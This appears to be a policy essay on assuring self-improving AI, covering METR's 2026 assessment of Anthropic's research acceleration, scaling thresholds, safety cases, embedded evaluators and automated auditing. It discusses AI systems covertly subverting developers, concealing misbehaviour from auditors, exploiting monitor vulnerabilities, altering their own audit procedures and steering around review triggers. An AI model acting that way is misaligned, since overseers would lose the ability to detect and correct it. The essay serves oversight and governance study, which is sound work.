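The nuclear industry has trouble modeling even ordinary software. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reports that the reliability of digital controls remains difficult to quantify, partly because operators have limited experience with them and don't classify their failures consistently. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026), a report for the NRC, adds that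 digital controls make common-cause failures harder to assess. If specialists with access to plant records have this much trouble with fixed programs, AI laboratories are unlikely to do better with systems that rewrite themselves.

Catastrophe insurers have somewhat different advantages. Water flows downhill, so an insurer can work out which houses a river would reach and compare the result with past floods. Flood risk usually changes little during a one-year policy, and the insurer can raise its price at renewal. It can also limit what it pays on each policy, which protects the insurer but doesn't reduce the damage a flood does.

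Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. Touzet and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found a serious lack of data, especially on rare and costly attacks. Attackers also adapt to new defences, so models based on past attacks soon become obsolete. One attack can also spread to many connected systems at once. The cyber insurance market suggests that insurers can do business with poor models if they limit their exposure. The payroll company could do the same with a daily payment limit that the agent can't change or get around. The company would then know the most it could lose in a day, even if nobody could estimate how often the agent would go wrong.

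### Methods that transfer

A fault tree can be useful without any probabilities. Suppose the failure at the top is "a dangerous version stays in use". For that to happen, the new version must have a dangerous flaw, and both the tests and the monitor must miss it. The analyst writes the possible causes under each of these three events. If "version 6 can't recognise this kind of flaw" appears under all of them, that one cause is enough to cause the whole failure. The laboratory can remove this shared cause by using an unrelated model as the monitor. It would have to redraw the tree whenever a new version gained an ability that could add a cause.

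Jackson and colleagues note that a standard Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of one event depends on others, can't contain a feedback loop, so arrows can't run from "better model" to "better research" and back again. An analyst can get around this by giving each version of the model its own variables. But ten variables for each of twelve versions make 120, and nobody has the data to estimate most of them.

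Stress tests may transfer best to self-improving AI, because they examine what would happen in a chosen scenario without requiring an estimate of how likely it is. Bank regulators test whether a bank would survive a severe recession. Aircraft makers have to show that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. A laboratory could assume that its next version will find security holes that the current one can't, and that the automated monitor will miss the intrusion. Staff would then have to show that they could detect it by other means and shut the system down within an hour.

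Touzet and colleagues doubt that such tests could guarantee safety, because nobody can list every credible accident for a general-purpose system, and AI models sometimes find ways around the rules people set. A pass would therefore cover only the scenarios tested, though the tests could still reveal something to fix. For the most severe risks, they argue that the probability must be zero and that developers should have to prove it. The nuclear industry doesn't meet that standard, since showing that a reactor would withstand a burst pipe doesn't show that it can never melt down. No one knows how to produce such a proof for today's AI models.

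Analysts can also use several imperfect models to compare safeguards. Two models' estimates of the expected damage might differ tenfold, but both might predict that adding an unrelated monitor would reduce it more than adding another copy of the existing one. Jackson and colleagues think this kind of agreement may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. The agreement would help a laboratory decide what to do next, but not whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

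Reviews also need a different schedule. Workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence, and not just the calendar, should trigger an update. Examples include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, and the failure of an assumption behind the estimate. For a self-improving system, the analyst could write down those assumptions in advance, such as "the monitor does not share weights with the system it watches" or "staff install no more than one new version a month". If any of them stopped being true, the laboratory would treat the estimate as expired. If the system improved quickly, estimates might expire faster than analysts could replace them, and participants already worried that risk modelling had too few resources. The laboratory would then have to hold back the next version until a new estimate was ready, or run it without one.

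## A test case: METR's assessment of Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic much as an outside auditor would. It first reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Later it spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, trying to measure how much AI had sped up the development of better AI.

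### The February risk report

Anthropic argued in a February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Claude model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, a problematic framing and answer options that were too coarse. METR had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and in a survey of 20 people each answer is worth five percentage points.

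METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, which dealt mainly with full automation. AI could speed up AI research a great deal before it could do all of it, so a laboratory could face much of the danger while truthfully reporting that no model could replace its researchers.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests had since suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so. The tests are the stronger evidence, since a company that had automated a field might not announce it. METR would probably have disagreed about the risk if it had only had Anthropic's report. Auditors likewise distinguish between whether a claim is true and whether management has supported it.

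Readers of the February report could not check much of this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* observed that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR saw some of that evidence but did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. It recommended that Anthropic run better surveys and report more leading indicators, measures that change before finished models show faster progress.

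### Eleven weeks of access

METR's larger assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what it received. Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, records of spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees, but the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic researchers met METR often, collected data and ran analyses. METR believed these two researchers knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration.

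METR called this access unprecedented, but it also described its "pipeline of information" as "relatively narrow" and said that Anthropic had refused a small number of requests, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (credits for using their models). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether the findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

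### Twice as fast, on tasks with clear answers

METR published its conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, for example, it would now rise by 19, and Anthropic would make almost two years of progress in one.

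The result depends on which models the analyst includes. Anthropic had recently reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks. METR got a higher figure because it added data from new models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. An outsider could not have reproduced METR's calculation, even by testing every Claude model on sale.

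According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR also varied the statistical method, the tests and the set of models, and almost every version still gave a figure of around two. The speed-up looked smaller when METR compared Anthropic's models with other developers' models instead of with Anthropic's earlier ones. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, some of the acceleration could end when it drew level.

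The philosopher Toby Ord read the scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such a run usually produces a one-off jump in ability. In the example above, if five of the 19 points came from such a jump, the underlying rate would be 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate, which is also Ord's estimate.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|
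| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | The company's assessment in September 2026 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7 times | Index scores without the newest internal models |
| METR, index scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Index scores with the newest internal models |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 or 3) | Index scores, interviews and redacted evidence |
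| Toby Ord | About 1.4 times | Index scores, allowing for the larger Mythos training run |

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. METR does say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That is a reason to give its estimate some weight, but critics can't test the redacted part of its argument.

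The index could overstate or understate progress. It covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On the other hand, METR observed that AI's scores in mathematics had not accelerated much even as AI solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

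### How much of it is due to AI

A laboratory can speed up for ordinary reasons, such as hiring more people or buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2.

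The 80% figure is very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. One published argument is that the speed-up began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, which makes the timing weaker evidence. Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. This argument is more persuasive, although a company can have several breakthroughs in a year.

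Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, where users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them, and because individual gains don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. By Amdahl's law, if AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and the other 45% no faster, the overall pace would only double.

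Most of the help came from AI assisting people. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic's researchers did describe early signs of these. The loop METR measured therefore still needed people and was well short of autonomous RSI.

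### Whether the acceleration will continue

METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power, experiments or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It said it was not confident in its current view of the bottlenecks, which had changed several times as it received more information. An 11-week search could also have missed a bottleneck. The public can't judge how thorough the search was, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

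A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, since progress may speed up once and then settle at the new rate. But METR reported signs that the speed-up might be increasing, and said it could not rule out much faster progress within six months.

Some commentators went further. Thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation put full RSI less than a year away. Shlegeris gave about a one in three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within the next year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI progress to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, said he had been seriously wrong, which is informative because he had made his prediction beforehand. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.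 These reactions are better evidence that progress has sped up than that it will keep speeding up.

### A threshold just short of two

Anthropic had already said how much acceleration would call for stronger safeguards. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a capability threshold for automated AI research, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes in detail. The threshold is met if Anthropic builds a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects two years' worth of progress in one year.

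The two years refer to progress at a baseline rate. Anthropic must compare its current pace with the pace it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

METR's figure of 1.9 is therefore not enough to determine whether Anthropic has met the threshold. Suppose again that the index used to rise by an average of 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If it once rose by 12 points a year for an extended period without much help from AI, the relevant ratio is 19/12, or about 1.6. Two careful analysts could disagree about whether the threshold has been met because they chose different baselines.

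In its August risk report, Anthropic said that leading indicators suggested an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR reviewed an unredacted version of the relevant section and published its review on the same day as its larger assessment. It calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, the last date the report covered.

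Anthropic's statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But it would also have been true if the figure had been 1.2, and the difference matters to a reader deciding how worried to be. METR could correct the impression because it had the private figures, whereas an auditor who saw only the public report would have found nothing false in it.

The measurements are too rough for a gap of 0.03 to decide anything. Treating the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around METR's later estimate as a rough guide to probability gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio was above 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

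### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR worked. By 10 November, Anthropic and its existing shareholders were offering shares worth up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The prospectus, which tells investors about the company and its risks, changed twice in about two weeks.

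On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic also said it might soon meet the threshold, although it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on its observations of current ones.

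The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in its system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Basing the decision on expectations is also sensible, because a company that waited for finished models' scores to show faster progress would add its safeguards after the work that produced those models was over.

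But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test score. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also prevented METR from sharing some material, including forecasts for future models. It is unclear whether METR's findings influenced the decision. Investors can sue over a prospectus that omits an important risk, so Anthropic also had a legal reason to disclose it.

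Financial incentives could lead Anthropic to understate or overstate acceleration, so an outside measurement is useful. A company that wants to avoid new safety duties may prefer a low estimate, while one that is selling shares may welcome a high one because faster progress suggests better products.

Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to monitor for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans stronger security research and more systematic tests of its models' alignment. On 10 November, it said only that it was evaluating the implications of having met the threshold. It had earlier told investors that it did not currently expect it could safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it might revise the policy to preserve human control.

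### Anthropic's reply

Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He said that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drove the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

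That is a good reason to hide a training method that a rival could copy, but a weaker reason to hide a forecast of how fast the company expects to improve, because a rival would learn little from the forecast about how to make the same improvements. Rivals might still use it to plan their own spending.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. By 12 November, the threshold decision, which was the most important answer to METR's question, had appeared only in a document for investors. Zinner had found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August risk report.

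### How it compares with an audit

METR's work was a fairly successful check on management's claims. METR found a survey answer that Anthropic had miscounted and a public statement that made the acceleration seem smaller than it was. It published both findings even though it depended on Anthropic for access.

METR's independence differs from that of a financial auditor. Unlike an auditor, METR doesn't collect a fee from the company it assesses. But the law requires large listed companies to have an audit, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could decline to invite it again. METR had also reviewed two earlier Anthropic reports on the risk of sabotage by its models and tested the company's systems for monitoring agents. Such experience helps an evaluator ask better questions, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

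The evidence was broad but came largely through Anthropic. The scores, sample tasks and many of the calculations were the company's, and two of its researchers supplied much of the data. METR could redo the analysis, which is a form of re-performance, but this might not reveal a mistake in the original scores or a result missing from the files. To check that the files were complete, an auditor would have to trace models and training runs from Anthropic's computing records to the data it handed over.

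The models changed during the assessment. One of the three new internal models finished training in July, shortly before METR arrived, another in August or September, and the third in September or October. METR included their results, so its conclusion was more current than if it had tested only the models available on its first day. METR's review of the August report was slower, and was published 113 days after the date the report covered. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven and a half months.

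The criteria were the weakest part of the assessment. Anthropic wrote the threshold, built the index and decided whether it had met the standard. The policy depends on words such as "plausible" and "substantial", and it calls for a comparison with research done without much help from AI, which nobody can now observe. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. More access would probably have narrowed that disagreement, but it couldn't have settled which baseline to use.

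The redactions have a parallel in financial auditing, where the public doesn't see the auditor's working papers. Investors read the company's accounts and a short opinion, and trust that the auditor has good evidence in its files. But accounting standards define what counts as revenue or a loss, and the PCAOB can inspect the files of a listed company's auditor and punish poor work. METR had no settled standard to apply, and no regulator routinely inspects its evidence. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

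The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi thinks that legislators should ask for the full report. Legislators could then check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions, but they would still need to decide which baseline to use and whether a speed-up of 1.97 should have led to the same precautions as one of 2.

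## Forms of assurance that might keep pace

METR's assessment measured how fast Anthropic was progressing, but it didn't require the company to do anything. Assurance can keep pace with a self-improving system only if someone who can act on the evidence receives it before the next version makes that evidence outdated. Developers, evaluators and researchers have proposed several ways to do this, from limits that trigger extra safeguards to a halt after every version.

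### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold resembles the risk tolerance in an ordinary risk model, but it is based on what a company's system can do instead of the harm it has caused so far, so the company can apply one without a record of past accidents. The evidence consists of test scores, staff surveys and estimates of how fast research is going. When this evidence shows that the company has reached the threshold, the company must take the measures it promised.

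Anthropic's threshold for AI R&D is reached when a model could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or when two years' progress happens in one. Under the 2025 version of its policy, the response to reaching it included a written case that addressed the risks from models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, and explained "how we have mitigated these risks to acceptable levels", according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that leading developers' policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

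Each company decides whether it has met those conditions. At Google DeepMind, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the response plan. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust could have requested an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report but had not.

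A threshold is useful only while the company can tell how close it is. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests of R&D ability have saturated: models score close to the maximum. If version 6 scores 97% and version 7 scores 99%, version 7 might be slightly better at research or far better. METR has the same trouble with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that their research abilities are "getting harder to measure".

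Measurement also takes time, so a company has to start an assessment before it reaches the threshold. Suppose the limit is a doubling of the pace of research, the speed-up grows by 10% a month, and an assessment takes three months. The company would have to start when the speed-up reached about 1.5, because 1.5 × 1.1³ is about 2. If growth rose to 20% a month, it would have to start at about 1.16, which might be hard to distinguish from noise.

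Some policies also cover only part of the self-improvement loop. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, applies to models used inside the company only "in some cases", and then only to risks from models evading oversight. OpenAI (2026) says that its separate Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires, but a company can change voluntary practices at any time.

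### Safety cases before training continues

A threshold marks when a company should worry, but the company still needs a way to show that continuing is safe. A safety case is meant to provide one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to decisions about development, including training. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases to decide whether a training run may continue.

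Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, plans to examine four claims at OpenAI that show what such a case might contain. Together, they would support the conclusion that a model isn't covertly working against its developers. The claims are that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as training records for the first and monitoring logs for the third.

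Laying out the argument shows which claims depend on others. An error like the one that exposed some of Claude's reasoning to the reward function would weaken the claim that reasoning reveals subversion. It would also weaken the claim about internal use if the monitors that found no subversion had relied on reading that reasoning. Even if the claims were independent, a laboratory that was 95% confident in each would be only about 81% confident that all four were true.

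The main benefit for an auditor is not having to recheck every claim after each change. A new editing tool might affect none of the four claims, whereas a change to the scoring function would mean rechecking the first, and a change to the monitor would mean rechecking the third. A risk analyst gets a list of assumptions to watch instead of a frequency that nobody can estimate.

A safety case may become outdated within days because the model keeps changing during the run. It therefore needs an expiry condition, such as a five-point rise on a test of hacking ability. The developer also writes the case and has an incentive to see it succeed. If version 6 of the model drafts the case for version 7, reviewers may approve the argument because it is persuasive, as Conitzer fears. Someone outside the project should try to refute the case, using evidence that its author didn't select.

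### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outsiders can do that properly only if they see more than the developer chooses to send them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that evaluators work inside AI laboratories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The two companies have since announced quite different terms.

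Anthropic's agreement with METR is the broadest, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. OpenAI announced four narrower pilots on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them.

| Evaluator and company | Scope | Access | Publication |
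|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic has no veto; METR can publicly dispute its narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Limited | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; whether models subvert control | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
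| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | As for Apollo, and nothing about models used only internally |

METR's new terms would fix some of the problems with its earlier assessment of Anthropic, when the company could redact any non-public information. Anthropic can now redact only certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's evaluators can also check for themselves whether the files they receive are complete, which was hard when much of their data came through two Anthropic employees.

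OpenAI's terms are weaker, and the restriction on Transluce matters most for self-improvement. If Transluce found a serious fault in an internal prototype like the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion, it couldn't publish the result. The board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete findings, so at least some people with authority over the company would know about the fault.

If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's evaluators, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a warning might therefore keep quiet. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report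 that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should welcome the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but still say plainly that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems fair, particularly because the evaluators can publicly explain how the limits affected their conclusions.

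Financial ties between evaluators and laboratories are another problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's evaluators, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

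Even fully independent evaluators could examine only a small part of a lab's work. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors regulators station in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with decades of established procedure. In the earlier example of a laboratory with 1,280 changes a day, six people spending 24 minutes on each change would review 120 a day. Like the payroll agent's auditor, they would do better to concentrate on the system's evaluator and improvement procedure.

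Rapid self-improvement could also make outside assessors' findings less useful by the time they are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. The delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but in a fast self-improvement loop, several new versions could appear before the public learned about a flaw in the first.

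### Regular reports on automated research

Embedded evaluators study one company at a time, so they can't easily show whether the whole industry is speeding up. Sarma and colleagues identify three figures that laboratories don't report systematically: how much of their research AI does, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Together with a measured speed-up, these would give a risk analyst early signs that last year's estimates no longer apply.

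Suppose a laboratory's models gain four points on a capability index every quarter, while the pace of its research rises from 1.5 times its old level to 1.6, then 1.8, then 2.2. The pace has risen by about 7%, 13% and 22% for equal gains in capability, as expected if the feedback is getting stronger. But if the computing power behind AI-directed experiments tripled over the same period, that could explain much of the increase. An analyst who knew only the speed-up, or only AI's share of the work, couldn't distinguish stronger feedback from added computing power.

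A regulator or board could use such figures to decide how often to repeat an assessment. Quarterly reviews might be enough while the pace was steady, with monthly reviews if it began to increase. Somebody would have to set the threshold for switching before the company had a reason to dispute it.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used AI and how fast it was progressing. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone had released a model. An audit tied to releases would miss a system that improved for months inside the laboratory. But the companies decided which private information METR could disclose, so the public report might still omit important figures.

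Companies also choose how to count, so one could classify a task as AI-led when a person wrote a detailed plan for it, and another might not. Even honest figures would be hard to compare until someone set common definitions and checked the records behind them. OpenAI has made a start by publishing data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz calls an excellent sign. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It gives more detail than a pass mark but doesn't show how good a model is at research.

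### Automated auditing, and who audits the auditor

Reports and embedded teams still leave periods when nothing is being checked. A program could cover those periods by inspecting every change and log as it appears, with people deciding how to respond to its alarms. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, one of the company's classifiers, or automated filters, had a gap that went unnoticed for 11 months. A daily automatic test that sent the filter a known dangerous request might have exposed the gap much sooner.

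Simple programs can check whether a control ran, but they can't judge whether an edit is dangerous. Only another AI model can make that judgement thousands of times a day. Suppose one change in 1,000 is dangerous, and the auditing model catches 90% of dangerous changes while wrongly flagging 2% of safe ones. With 1,280 changes a day, it would raise about 27 alarms, of which roughly one would be real. People could easily investigate 27 changes a day, though not all 1,280, but after weeks of false alarms they might stop investigating carefully.

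Current models may not reach that accuracy. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found the agents' output often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He and his colleagues knew this and could check the claims they relied on, but a laboratory that wanted a clean result might have less reason to do so.

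People could test an auditing model by planting faults for it to find. If it finds 90 out of 100, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between about 83% and 94%. Not every auditor would then need another auditor above it, because the chain can stop at a test that people understand, run by software simple enough for them to read. They can see that the model missed a planted fault without following its reasoning.

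But the result holds only until either model changes. A frozen auditor is easier to test, but the system it watches can overtake it, and upgrading the auditor means measuring its detection rate again. A system capable of hiding evidence might also report every planted fault while concealing others. METR warns that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and recommends treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical. In 2026, its staff found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI after three weeks of testing at each.

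Pu and colleagues add that if a system can alter its own audit or rollback procedures, later changes may undermine oversight. As with a release pipeline, the system under audit must therefore have no access to the auditing model, its logs or the planted faults.

### Stopping after each version

The surest way to keep a review from going out of date is for the laboratory to wait for the result before finishing the next version. Suppose a laboratory finishes a new version every two weeks and a proper review takes six. If it starts each version only after the last has passed, each one takes eight weeks, four times as long as before. If it can work on the next version during the review but can't finish it until the review ends, it completes one every six weeks, three times as long as before. If it doesn't wait at all, it will have built three more versions by the time it learns whether the first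 was safe.

Adding reviewers would not remove the delay unless it shortened each review. Three teams working in rotation on six-week reviews could deliver a verdict every two weeks, but each verdict would concern a version that already had three descendants. Six weeks is not a pessimistic estimate, since Transluce's pilot will take that long to cover only OpenAI's post-training alignment tests. Apollo's pilot will last four months, and METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks.

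A laboratory that cared only about speed would build on each version without waiting for the verdict, and discard work when a version failed. Suppose one version in ten has a serious flaw. Each time one fails, the laboratory discards that version and its three descendants, losing eight weeks' work. On average it also produces nine sound versions per failure, which takes another 18 weeks, or half a year in total. A laboratory that waited for each verdict would have about three sound versions in that time.

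The argument for waiting is therefore that deleting a model cannot undo some of the harm it causes. While a flawed version is under review, it can act, write training data for its successors, or weaken the records that investigators would need. The Hugging Face intrusion took only days, much less time than a six-week review.

A less demanding rule would give every version a quick check and reserve the full review for those that changed the evaluator, the monitors or the improvement procedure, or that showed a large jump in ability. If one version in five needed the full review and the quick checks fitted into the normal cycle, the average version would take 3.2 weeks, and the laboratory would keep a little over 60% of its former pace. But it would depend on the quick check to identify the versions that need full review, and a system that learned what triggers a full review might, without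 anyone intending it, come to favour changes that avoid one.

Changes to the improvement procedure need a special test because their effects show up in later versions. Pu and colleagues propose "paired continuations". The laboratory could let one copy of a version keep improving itself with the old procedure and a second copy do so with the new one. It would give both the same budget and score both on the same outside tests. If the second copy gained ability faster but lost a safety property that the first one kept, the reviewers would know that the new procedure caused the loss. With a two-week cycle, following both copies for three generations would take six weeks.

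Someone also needs the authority to stop a training run. Transluce's published terms let it request more access, appeal to a board committee and report what OpenAI refused, but they don't list this power. If the laboratory's managers make that decision, they must weigh a reviewer's doubts against months of lost progress.

### The dispute over slowing down

A laboratory that stopped after each version would fall behind its rivals unless they did the same. In his September essay, Amodei therefore called for industry coordination on the pace of progress, global cooperation, and embedded evaluators. He had already described the mismatch in speed between AI and political institutions in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compared the institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. If institutions can't speed up enough, they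 can keep pace only if development slows down.

According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei's June proposal would also let a government agency block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Qualified outsiders would have to test models for risks in four areas, including automated R&D. Amodei compares this system to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft.

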